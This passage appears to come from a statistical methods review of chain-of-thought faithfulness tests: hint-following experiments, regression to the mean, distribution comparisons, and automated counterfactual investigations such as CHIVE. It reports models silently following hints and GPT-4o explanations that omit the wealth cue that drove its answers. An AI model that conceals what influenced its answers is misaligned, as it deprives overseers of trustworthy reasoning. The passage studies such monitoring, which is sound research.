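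In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) subtract instead of dividing. They take the share of all questions on which the model follows the hint without acknowledging it, and subtract the share on which it chooses the same option without the hint. In the example above, the model follows the hint silently on 149 of the 1,000 questions. If it would choose the hinted option on 3% of questions without the hint, the result is 14.9% − 3%, or 11.9%. This method measures the chance rate directly, so it doesn't assume that chance switches are spread evenly. But a model that rarely follows hints will get a low score even if it conceals every hint it follows, so Dhoot and colleagues also report concealment separately.

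They use only questions that the model answers correctly in at least two of four runs. This removes many of the questions on which the model is guessing, but a question that it gets right 40% of the time still passes about half the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, made no correction for chance. The experiment covered 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Each model answered each question once without a hint, and Young compared that answer with all six hinted ones, so one unusual unhinted answer can cause several errors. For example, a model might nearly always choose a particular wrong option but happen to choose another in the unhinted run. If the hints point to its usual choice, all six hinted answers may look like switches that the hints caused.

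For one of the six hints, Young added no text and just reordered the options so that the target answer came first. This produced 186 switches in almost 6,000 runs, or about 3%. That is within the range that Chua and Evans found with a neutral phrase, so many of these switches may be due to chance. Young left this hint out of the comparison of hint types because the automatic check had no inserted words to search for. The other hints produced far more switches, so chance probably matters much less for them.

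DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 74.8% of its switches in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Chance switching can't explain this difference, because correcting for it would raise Young's figure further. Young's suggested explanations are more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of what counts as mentioning the hint. The measured rate also depends on the method of judging. On the same 10,276 switches from all 12 models, one judge classified 69.7% as acknowledging the hint, while a combination of keyword matching and three other judges classified 82.6% that way.

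The reasoning can also mention the hint in some runs and not in others. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that models mention hints much more often when they have a larger budget for generating text. They argue that leaving out a hint often shows only that the reasoning is incomplete, since a short text can't describe everything that influenced an answer. If a model mentions a hint in 25% of independent runs, a tester who samples five runs will see at least one mention 76% of the time. A single run that doesn't mention the hint is therefore weak evidence that the model consistently conceals it.

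### Regression to the mean

Anthropic's experiment included both correct and wrong hints, and chance is much harder to correct for when the hint is correct. A switch to a correct hint can occur only if the first answer was wrong. But a model that usually solves the problem may have made a mistake in that one run, and it will then tend to answer correctly in the next run with or without a hint.

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. When researchers select cases because a first measurement was unusually low, the second measurement will on average be higher, even if nothing has changed. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and the hint has no effect. The chance that it is wrong in the first run and right in the second is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, which is half the self-disagreement rate. The tester selects these pairs. In them, the model solved the problem without using the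 hint, so its reasoning correctly leaves the hint out, but the tester counts the omission as concealment.

Anthropic's correction removes only some of these errors, because chance switches do not spread evenly across the options when one of them is correct. In the table, each question has four options, and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. The hint has no effect, so the last column should be zero in every row.

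| How often the model solves the problem | Wrong, then right | Right on the second run, if wrong on the first | Share of switches the correction attributes to the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 21% | 30% | 22% |
| 60% | 24% | 60% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 90% | 96% |

The first row would give a negative value, which counts here as zero. The correction does worst for problems the model nearly always solves, because nearly all the chance switches go to the correct answer rather than to the other options.

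A 2026 replication applied Anthropic's score to thirty models, most of them newer. The newer Claude models still followed hints, but they followed wrong ones less often than the older models had. All thirty models appeared less open about correct hints than about wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 points. To find out how much of this was regression to the mean, the researchers took the questions each model had first missed and reran them without the hint, for five runs in total. They dropped the questions that the model got right in any run, about 41%, and the median gap fell to 19 points.

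Regression to the mean therefore seems to explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the gap remained in every model. Some chance switches must have survived the filter, because a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail four further runs in a row 41% of the time. Part of the remaining gap may also come from the judge's criterion, which required the reasoning to depend on the hint. This is hard to establish when the reasoning also contains a valid solution.

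The replication's main judge rated DeepSeek-R1 as much more open about hints than Anthropic had reported, but an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave a figure close to Anthropic's.

### How many of the selected problems could the model already solve?

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on mathematics problems at temperature 0.7. When a model got a problem wrong, they asked it again and added a hint, in which they suggested the correct answer but said they were not sure of it. They kept the 185 Llama cases and 70 Qwen cases in which the model switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint.

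On a fresh run without the hint, Llama solved 59% of its 185 problems. Only 47 of the 185 (25%) remained unsolved in two further runs, compared with 20 of Qwen's 70 (29%). If Llama had a 59% chance of solving every problem on each run, about 17% would have remained unsolved after two runs. The observed 25% suggests that the set mixes problems Llama usually solves with others it almost never solves.

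The 59% also limits how many switches the hint can have caused. Suppose Llama solves a problem 60% of the time without the hint, and the hint never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The hint can raise the rate to at most 100%, so at least 60 of every 100 correct answers with the hint would have been correct anyway. Across the whole set, the hint caused at most about 41% of the switches, plus or minus roughly 7 points of sampling error. Most of the reasoning that the selection rule labels as concealing a hint therefore probably led to answers that the hint didn't cause.

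Angdembay and colleagues describe each case as an observed change between two sampled answers, and they state that it does not show that the model was unable to solve the problem. They collected the cases to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity. The probe learned to distinguish reasoning after an unmentioned hint from ordinary correct reasoning. The researchers then tested whether it could also pick out the unfaithful explanations among wrong answers that human annotators had labeled. Llama's probe scored 0.616 on average across the model's layers (p = 0.017), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

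The researchers argue that if chance switches had produced this result, the score should have fallen toward 0.5 when they trained the probe only on the 47 problems that Llama failed in both further runs. It fell only to 0.596, keeping most of its advantage over guessing, which is some evidence that noise does not explain the whole result. But with only 47 cases the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078), so the stricter test is inconclusive. Qwen's probe did no better than guessing on either the full or the stricter set.

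The stricter set also contains some chance switches, since a problem that Llama solves 30% of the time will remain unsolved in two further runs 49% of the time. Its problems are also harder on average than those used for the ordinary correct reasoning, which the model had solved at the first attempt, so a probe could learn to recognize difficult problems instead of unmentioned hints. The researchers partly address this with a probe that used only the questions. It scored below 0.5 on the annotated explanations, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the main result.

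Even if the probe result is correct, it applies only to the set as a whole. It doesn't show that the hint caused any particular switch, so it can't justify labeling an individual piece of reasoning as concealment.

Testers can avoid most of the problem by selecting questions with one set of runs and measuring the effect with another. Suppose a model misses 500 questions in its first run. The tester runs all 500 again, once without the hint and once with it, and the model gets 150 right the first time and 250 the second. About 150 of the 250 switches would have happened anyway, and the hint accounts for about 100. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 40 of the 250, the uncorrected score is 40/250, or 16%. The corrected score is 40/100, or 40%, assuming that only answers influenced by the hint mention it. This control works for both correct and wrong hints, because it doesn't depend on how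 chance switches are spread over the options. To learn which questions the hint affected, the tester needs many runs of each one, with and without the hint.

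## Experiments that compare distributions of answers

A flipped answer shows only that two runs differed. To learn how much an edit to the prompt changed the model's behavior, researchers can compare each answer's probability before and after the edit. They can read these probabilities directly from some models, but for others they have to estimate them by running each prompt many times.

### Using the model's own probabilities

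Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, revised the counterfactual test of Atanasova and colleagues, which inserts a word into the input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. They objected that the original test considers only the model's top answer, so an insertion that raises an option's probability from 49% to 51% counts as relevant, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not, although the second shift is 24 times as large. They also objected that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since that would include every inserted word. An explanation is informative only if it mentions the factors that mattered and leaves out those that did not.

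Their replacement, the *correlational counterfactual test*, measures the effect of each insertion by the *total variation distance*,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities of the answers before and after the insertion, and the sum runs over all possible answers. For a yes-or-no answer, the distance is the size of the shift without its sign. The move from 49% to 51% gives 0.02 and the move from 1% to 49% gives 0.48.

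In one example, Llama 2 70B had to decide whether a sentence about people in a carriage pulled by four horses implies that the horses are scrawny. It first answered that they could be scrawny or not. When the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", the distance between the old and new answer distributions was 0.7, and the model explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. The reasoning is poor, but the explanation correctly cites the word that changed the answer.

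The researchers repeat this for many insertions and correlate the distance with whether the explanation mentions the word. Because a mention is either present or absent, the correlation simplifies to

r = (mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not) / SD(TVD) × √(share mentioned × share not mentioned).

Suppose four inserted words have distances of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two words, the correlation is 0.96. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.19. If they mention all four, the correlation is undefined because mentions don't vary, so repeating the input in the explanation no longer helps.

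Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on three datasets. e-SNLI has pairs of sentences like the one about the horses, ECQA has common-sense questions with five options, and in ComVE the model has to pick which of two sentences violates common sense. These are the results for the largest model when it answered first and explained afterward.

| Dataset | Unfaithful explanations, by flips | Correlation of effect and mention |
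|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations are the most faithful of the three sets by the flip measure but the least faithful by the correlation. The model's ECQA explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect. If half the explanations mention the inserted word, a correlation of 0.411 means that the mentioned words had an average effect 0.82 standard deviations larger than the others. A correlation of 0.083 means a difference of only 0.17 standard deviations.

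The correlation has no effect threshold. If every insertion moved the answer by less than 2 points, but the explanations mentioned exactly the words with the larger effects, the correlation could still be close to 1. It also doesn't depend on the direction of the effect or on what the explanation says about the word. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation would score just as well as long as it mentioned the right words. A rationale consistency test needs both a threshold and a direction, so a high correlation cannot replace it. The correlation measures how well a model's explanations track effects in general, so a tester cannot use it to confirm one particular reason.

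### When the probabilities are unavailable or misleading

When a model gives its answer first and the answer is a single token, a tester can record the answer's probability directly, without sampling noise. Estimating a probability near 50% to within 1 percentage point by sampling would take about 9,600 runs.

This advantage disappears if the model explains or reasons before it answers, because the recorded probability then applies only to the reasoning that precedes it. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to yes in 70% of runs and to no in the rest. Once it has written reasoning that favors yes, the probability of yes may be 99%, and after the opposite reasoning it may be 1%. A tester who records one probability before the edit and one after could find a distance of 0.98 even if the edit had no effect. Siegel and colleagues also tested models that explained before answering, with one explanation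 per prompt, so those results still depend on comparisons between single runs.

A tester who cannot see a model's probabilities can estimate the distance from repeated runs, but the estimate will usually be too high when the true distance is small. A distance cannot be negative, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out. If a model answers yes in 70% of runs with or without the edit, the true distance is zero, but 50 runs on each prompt will give an average estimate of about 0.07. With five equally likely options, the average estimate will be about 0.16.

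Noise in the estimated distances also weakens their correlation with mentions. If half the variation in the estimates were random error, a true correlation of 0.41 would appear as about 0.29. A tester who does too few runs could therefore conclude that a model's explanations are less faithful than they are.

### Fifty runs per question

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for models that provide only samples. It begins with a question about two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A is an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man. Candidate B is a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. In 100 runs at temperature 0.7, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose Candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time.

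The explanations cited traits or skills in more than 80% of runs and age in more than 60%. None of the 200 explanations mentioned gender, so the true rate of mentioning it is probably below 2%. The rate of choosing Candidate B fell by 44 points, from 74% to 30%, with a 95% interval of about 32 to 56 points. This is strong evidence that gender mattered, even with a 30-point threshold. A tester who ran each version once would have had only a 52% chance of seeing the model switch from B to A.

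The researchers discarded runs in which the model declined to choose, so the rates cover only runs with a clear choice. The experiment also does not rule out effects of age and skills, since the other candidate's qualities may have roughly balanced each one. To test those reasons, the researchers would have to edit age and skills separately.

The full method does this for every relevant piece of information in a question, which Matton and colleagues call a *concept*. GPT-4o lists the concepts and writes new versions of the question that remove or replace one concept at a time. The model under test answers each version 50 times at temperature 0.7. For three-way and four-way choices, the researchers measure the effect of an edit by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

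D = Σ P′(y) ln[P′(y) / P(y)],

where P(y) is the probability of answer y on the original question and P′(y) its probability on the edited one. In the nursing example D is 0.42. If a concept has several alternative values, they average the divergences.

The divergence can rank effects very differently from the total variation distance, as these yes-or-no examples show.

| Rate of yes, before and after | Most common answer changes | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
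|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, then 51% | Yes | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 2%, then 4% | No | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 1%, then 49% | No | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| 49%, then 1% | No | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 90%, then 40% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The divergence gives more weight to answers that were rare before the edit, and it changes if the two prompts are swapped. Siegel and colleagues chose the total variation distance partly to avoid both properties. When computed from raw counts, the divergence is also infinite if an answer never appears in 50 original runs but appears once after the edit. Even when all the answers are common, an edit with no effect gives an average divergence of about 0.04 with three options and 50 runs on each prompt.

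For each concept, the researchers also record how often the explanations imply that it influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the effects of its concepts and these rates. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

### What the comparisons revealed

Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions from BBQ, a dataset about social stereotypes, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For BBQ alone, they collected 14,900 responses per model.

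One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which man is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing and never their wealth. But removing the activities had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), while editing the men's wealth had a large effect (0.64). When the information about wealth was removed, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model reluctant to judge people when the question mentioned their social status, and that its explanations hid this influence.

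In one medical question, a young woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations never mentioned that she was alert and oriented at the hospital, yet removing this detail changed its most common answer from cognitive-behavioral therapy to inpatient psychiatric therapy. The explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect (0.07, compared with 0.32 for her being alert and oriented).

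They also always mentioned the anorexia, whose removal had an effect of only 0.04. The anorexia may still have mattered, because the model could infer it from her refusal of meals and her belief that she was overweight. This is another case in which several causes can each produce the same answer. The researchers plan to remove related concepts together.

### Borrowing data from related edits

With 50 runs on each prompt, a simple comparison of two rates has 80% power only for shifts of about 27 percentage points or more. Matton and colleagues therefore combine data from related edits in a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. They assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size. For example, if gender affects a language model's answer to one question about job applicants, it probably affects the answers to other such questions.

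They pick one answer y_b as a baseline and write the probability of every other answer y as

ln[P(y) / P(y_b)] = α + βI,

where I is 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one. The intercept α describes the original answers, and β is the effect of the edit. Each β comes from a normal distribution with mean zero, and all edits in the same category share its spread σ. The model estimates σ from the data. The mean is zero because similar concepts can push answers in opposite directions. For example, swapping genders may help Candidate A in one question and Candidate B in another.

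If most effects in a category are small, the estimated σ will be small, and the statistical model will pull all the estimates in that category toward zero. This reduces noise, but it also shrinks any unusually large effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that the original rate of yes is known to be 70%. An edit lowers the true rate to 30%, and the model under test says yes in 15 of 50 runs on the edited prompt.

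| Spread of effects in the category (σ) | Runs on the edited prompt | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a typical effect of about 20 points | 50 | 37 points |
| 0.3, a typical effect of about 6 points | 50 | 21 points |
| 0.3, a typical effect of about 6 points | 500, of which 150 are yes | 37 points |

In the second row, pooling would lead a tester with a 30-point threshold to reject a reason whose true effect was 40 points. But it would also cut the random error for an irrelevant edit from about 6.5 points to 3, which would otherwise take four times as many runs. Pooling is therefore useful for describing typical effects but risky for judging a reason whose effect is exceptional.

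The risk of pooling depends on the categories. GPT-4o initially sorted the BBQ concepts into 40 categories, most of them too small to share much information, so the researchers merged them into three: identity, behavior and context. Identity includes race, gender, wealth and physical ability. Pooling assumes that these have effects of similar size, so if a model had a strong gender bias and no other bias, pooling would understate it.

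The published estimates vary widely within categories. For GPT-4o, editing physical ability had an effect of 0.03 in a question about which of two office workers is productive, while editing race and gender had an effect of 1.24 in a question about who was trying to buy drugs. For Claude, most context effects were 0.03 or less, but the timing of events in a question about a party had an effect of 0.40. That estimate was made after pooling, so 50 runs were enough for this exception to still stand out, although the raw effect may have been larger.

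Large effects can also make pooling less useful for the rest of their category. In one question about which person stayed in the car, the story gives the answer, and editing the people's behavior had an effect of 3.88 for GPT-4o. Effects this large increase the estimated spread of behavior effects, so pooling does less to reduce noise in the small ones. A tester can check the assumption behind pooling by fitting the data with and without it, then collecting several hundred extra runs for any edit whose estimate changes a lot.

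### Wide intervals and misleading correlations

Most questions have fewer than ten concepts, and many of the BBQ questions have only three or four, so the correlation for a single question is very unstable. If the effects and mentions of three concepts were unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation would be above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. Matton and colleagues therefore also pool the correlations across questions. The table gives the resulting scores with their 90% *credible intervals*, the ranges that contain the true score with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

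| Model | Social stereotypes (BBQ) | Medical questions (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5's explanations were more faithful than those of the two more advanced models. The intervals overlap so much that this ranking is uncertain, at least on these questions.

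More runs would barely narrow the intervals. The researchers' model assumes that the scores of individual questions have a standard deviation of 1 around the dataset's average. With 30 questions, this assumption produces an interval of about ±0.30 even if every question's score is known exactly, and the published intervals are almost exactly that wide. A standard deviation of 1 is the largest possible for a number between −1 and 1, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. Estimating the standard deviation from the data would give a fairer comparison.

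To check whether 30 questions were enough, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 5 to 30 questions from the same 30, with repeats allowed. From 15 questions upward, the average score changed by no more than 0.03, and GPT-3.5 always ranked first. This is weaker support than it appears, because the average over many resamples tends to stay close to the original result even if another 30 questions would give a different one. The variation between resamples is more informative about how much the result depends on which questions were chosen. The check also varied only the number of questions, so it does not show whether 20 runs per question would have been enough or whether 50 were too few.

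A score can also be high when no edit has much effect. In the question about the office workers, one uses a wheelchair and types on a laptop, and the other jogs after work and writes in a notebook. GPT-4o's explanations always cited these activities and never the other concepts. Its score was 0.80, which Matton and colleagues describe as relatively high. The estimated effects of the activities, the shared office and the workers' physical abilities were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03. The score is high because the calculation rescales the effects within each question, which turns a difference of 0.01 into a large one.

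In a rationale consistency test, the claim that the activities determined GPT-4o's answer would fail any reasonable threshold, unless another part of the question was enough to produce the same answer. The tester should therefore look at effect sizes before the correlation, and leave out questions where no edit has a clear effect.

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used the same measure with 25 runs per prompt and 20 questions per dataset. They concluded that worked examples, prompt wording and training all affect faithfulness. Their 90% intervals are also about 0.6 wide, and within each dataset every interval overlaps every other. On the medical questions, the intervals for 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt include zero.

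The largest difference for GPT-4.1-mini was on BBQ, where its score was 0.61 with a plain prompt and 0.25 when it had to reason first and then answer separately. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The score fell only from 0.51 to 0.49 when the worked examples were borrowed from another model. The same questions appear in each condition, so a paired analysis could be more precise. These results are too uncertain to support advice on how to write prompts, although overlapping intervals do not rule out real differences.

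### Testing replies in free text

The methods described so far need a fixed list of possible answers. Open-ended replies, such as treatment plans, aren't chosen from a list, and two of them can give the same advice in different words. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) developed a test for such replies called *distribution-based perturbation analysis*.

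1. Run the model k times on the original prompt and k times on the edited one.
2. Convert each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity of two replies from the angle between their lists.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original replies, and separately those between an original and an edited reply.
4. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ. The researchers use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each set with the average of the two and is zero only if they have the same distribution.
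5. Shuffle all 2k replies, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with these groups. Do this B times.

If the edit has no effect, it does not matter which prompt produced which reply, so the real grouping should give a typical score. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real grouping) / (1 + B).

This is a *permutation test*. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions and requires no new runs of the model. It shuffles whole replies because each reply contributes to many of the similarities, so the similarities are not independent. More shuffles make the p-value more precise, but they cannot make up for too few replies. With three replies per prompt there are only 20 ways to divide them, so a p-value much below 5% would be meaningless.

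Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before it. They expected little change in the answers for four medical roles and a clear change for a comedian, a child, a robot from the future and a reviewer for an AI conference. The table shows how many results were significant at the 5% level.

| Models | Medical roles | Other roles |
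|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

The two larger models behaved roughly as expected. The smaller ones changed about as often for medical roles as for the others, and Rauba and colleagues conclude that they are less robust. Chance alone would make only one or two of the 28 tests with medical roles significant, so some of those changes are probably real. But across all 72 tests, about four would be significant if no role had any effect. After a Bonferroni correction, at most two of the 18 significant results would survive, both for the comedian. That correction would also require at least 1,439 shuffles, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above the corrected threshold.

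The raw scores are hard to interpret. Most non-significant scores are around 0.2, not zero, because two finite samples of similarities always differ somewhat. A score of 0.24 for Gemma-2-9B as a nurse was significant, but a score of 0.28 for Mistral-7B as a reviewer was not. The shuffled groups give the scores expected by chance. Subtracting their average from the observed score would give a more useful measure of the effect, which would average zero when the edit does nothing.

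Whether a role has a significant effect also depends on how the tester measures similarity. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5 with the original embedding model, but all four did with each of three other embedding models, although their scores were much lower than those for the comedian and the child. The doctor role, for instance, scored 0.21 with the original embeddings and was not significant, but scored 0.07 with another model and was highly significant. In a separate comparison of distance measures, all eight roles were significant under energy distance. The earlier non-significant results for medical roles are therefore poor evidence that the replies stayed the same.

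Rauba and colleagues also show how to check the test using edits with predictable effects. They asked models for advice on a patient's risk of heart disease and changed either details that should not affect the recommendation, such as the name, or details that should, such as cholesterol. The share of irrelevant edits that produce significant results estimates the false positive rate, which is how often the model reacts when it shouldn't. The share of relevant edits that produce significant results estimates how often the test detects a change it should find. Phi-3 detected the largest share of relevant changes at a false positive rate of 1%, but Mistral-7B detected the largest share at 5%.

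### Any change or the predicted change

The test by Rauba and colleagues detects any change in meaning that the embeddings capture, not only the change a rationale predicts. If a tester removes the nursing certificate from the job application, the model's replies will stop discussing the certificate. This alone could make the result significant, even if the model shortlists the applicant just as often. A tester who took that result as support for the rationale would be wrong, and more runs would make this error more likely.

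The test can also make the opposite error and miss a change in the decision. Two long replies, one recommending the applicant and one rejecting them, may describe the same qualifications in the same words and differ only in the last sentence. Their embeddings could then be too similar for the test to detect the difference.

The tester can solve both problems by first recording whether each reply shows the predicted behavior, and then comparing the prompts. The tester can still use shuffling, but should compare the behavior rates instead of the similarities and count only shifts in the predicted direction. For a yes-or-no behavior, this is a one-sided Fisher's exact test. The test on embeddings is more useful for exploration, when nobody knows yet what an edit might change.

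A continuous measure of faithfulness can be sensitive and statistically reliable and still lead to the wrong conclusion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures on two models, one of which should have been more faithful by an external criterion. One measure used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to record how much the answers shifted when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning. The difference between the models was statistically significant but in the wrong direction, because the more faithful model showed the smaller shift. Measures based on entropy and gradients ranked the models correctly.

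### Continuous and binary measures

Siegel and colleagues gave theoretical reasons for measuring changes in probability instead of flips. A benchmark for faithfulness measures offers an empirical comparison. It uses a model that has been given new facts, and pairs of explanations in which only one fits those facts. For example, if the model has learned that Genghis Khan had seven children, an explanation that cites seven should be more faithful than one that cites eleven, so a good measure will rate it higher.

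The designers tested four measures of how altering an explanation affects the model's answer. The binary versions record only whether the answer changes, and the continuous versions record how much its probability changes. The table shows how often each measure scored the faithful explanation higher for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Change to the explanation | Binary, fact-checking task | Continuous, fact-checking task | Continuous, range over four tasks |
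|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 3% | 75% | 47% to 75% |
| Replace it with dots | 1% | 82% | 43% to 82% |
| Add mistakes | 7% | 49% | 44% to 58% |
| Paraphrase it | 28% | 56% | 51% to 61% |

The continuous version of all four measures did better than the binary version on all four tasks. Most of this advantage probably comes from ties. A binary measure often gives both explanations the same rating, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. A continuous measure almost always rates one of them higher, so it should be right about half the time even if the difference is only noise. Five of the 16 continuous results were below 50%, and many of the others were only slightly above it.

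The results also varied between models. On the fact-checking task, the continuous measure that replaces the explanation with dots was right 82% of the time for Qwen but 28% for Gemma-2-9B. The designers suggest that some alterations produce strange text, so the probabilities may change because the input is unusual rather than because the model relied on the explanation.

Continuous measures are still the better choice when a tester can estimate their noise, because they keep information about effect size that a flip discards. To estimate the noise, the tester can apply the same measure to two sets of runs on an unchanged prompt, then to harmless edits of similar length. If the edit that tests the rationale does not score clearly higher than both, a small positive score is no reason to believe the rationale.

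## Automated investigations of behavior found in real conversations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance which influences to test. A company that wants to know why its model did something odd in a real conversation has no list of influences to start from. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to search for the reasons automatically. One language model identifies an unexpected behavior in another, proposes reasons for it, and edits the prompt to test them. The proposed reasons therefore come from the investigating model, not the model under test.

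### From a conversation to a labeled claim

For the evaluation data, the target model answers each prompt 30 times at temperature 1. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads all 30 replies and rates how unexpected the behavior is on a scale from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3 and the behavior occurs in at least 30% of the replies, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that can be answered from a single reply. The question's wording never changes afterward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers it for every reply, and the share of yes answers is the behavior rate.

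Next, Opus investigates the cause. It makes 10 to 15 edits per behavior for evaluation data, or 5 to 8 in a shorter version that produces training data, and gets a fresh batch of replies after each edit. It sees each result before choosing the next edit and writes an explanation at the end. Finally, Opus acts as a judge and rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. For evaluation data, five such ratings must average at least 8.

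Karvonen and colleagues rely on claims about single edits rather than treating the explanations as true, because many of the explanations probably contain mistakes or leave out important causes. Each claim is that a particular edit changes the behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points, in either direction. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses up to four edits per investigation, two that reveal the most about the cause and two that count against a plausible alternative. For Gemma-3-27B, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims.

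### Nine edits to one prompt

In one investigation, for example, the parameter names max and min seemed to mislead Gemma about the randomNum function. Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 runs. The table lists some of the edits the investigator tried, and its last column gives the label each result would receive as a claim, under rules explained below.

| Edit | Error rate | Change from 87% | Label |
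|---|---|---|---|
| Rename both parameters, to a and b | 3% | −83 points | True |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% | −80 | True |
| Rename both, to multiplier and offset | 10% | −77 | True |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% | −70 | True |
| Rename both, to range and offset | 20% | −67 | True |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | −43 | None |
| Rename both, to upper and lower | 57% | −30 | None |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% | −13 | False |
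| Show the function without the other code | 93% | +7 | False |

Renaming both parameters to a and b reduced the error to 1 of 30 runs. The 95% interval for the drop, based on the Wilson limits for the two rates, is about 62 to 92 points, far above 30 points. Renaming either parameter alone worked nearly as well, so the mistake depended on the two names appearing together. In the problem with the certificate and the hospital experience, by contrast, either one was enough.

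The written explanation is less reliable than the measurements. It lists the hypothesis that Gemma notices the problem but keeps quiet to be helpful as refuted, because the error persisted in 43% of runs when the prompt asked for bugs. But that request clearly lowered the error rate, by 43 points (interval about 22 to 65), so the result can't rule out reluctance to criticize as a partial cause. The explanation also states that Gemma identified the correct range in 97% of runs after the renaming, but a "no" from the classifier means only that the reply did not make the specified mistake, and some of those replies never summarized the range.

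CHIVE can also test reasons that the target model gives. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering. One prompt listed 14 shows and asked for a short story about two of them. Qwen chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from first on the list to last, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. Popularity alone can't explain the original choice, since moving the show did not make it less popular. It may still have contributed, and testing that would require putting an obscure show first.

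### What the gap between 15 and 50 points buys

A claim asserts a shift of at least 30 points, but Karvonen and colleagues label it true only if the measured shift is at least 50 points and false only if it is at most 15. They discard claims with measured shifts in between. The cutoffs are therefore 20 points above the 30-point threshold and 15 points below it. With 30 runs on each prompt and rates near 50%, the standard error of the shift is about 13 points, so these margins are roughly 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors.

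The gap makes both kinds of mislabeling much rarer. With a single cutoff at 30 points, an edit that has no effect on a behavior with a 50% rate would be labeled true 2.7% of the time. With the cutoff for true at 50 points, this happens about 0.013% of the time. The chance of labeling a real fall from 75% to 25% as false drops from 3% to 0.15%.

But the gap also excludes many real causes. A behavior that occurs in 45% of runs can't fall by 50 points, so even an edit that eliminates it gets no label. For behaviors that occur in 30% to 50% of runs, only edits that make the behavior more common can count as true. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would like to include less frequent behaviors, which would take more runs. Behaviors below 30% rarely enter the data.

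Moderate effects are also excluded. Most reasons of the form "partly because" would probably produce shifts between 15 and 50 points, as the request to find bugs did. Someone writing exam questions with clear answers can drop these cases, but a tester who has to judge one particular rationale cannot, and should report a result in this range as undecided.

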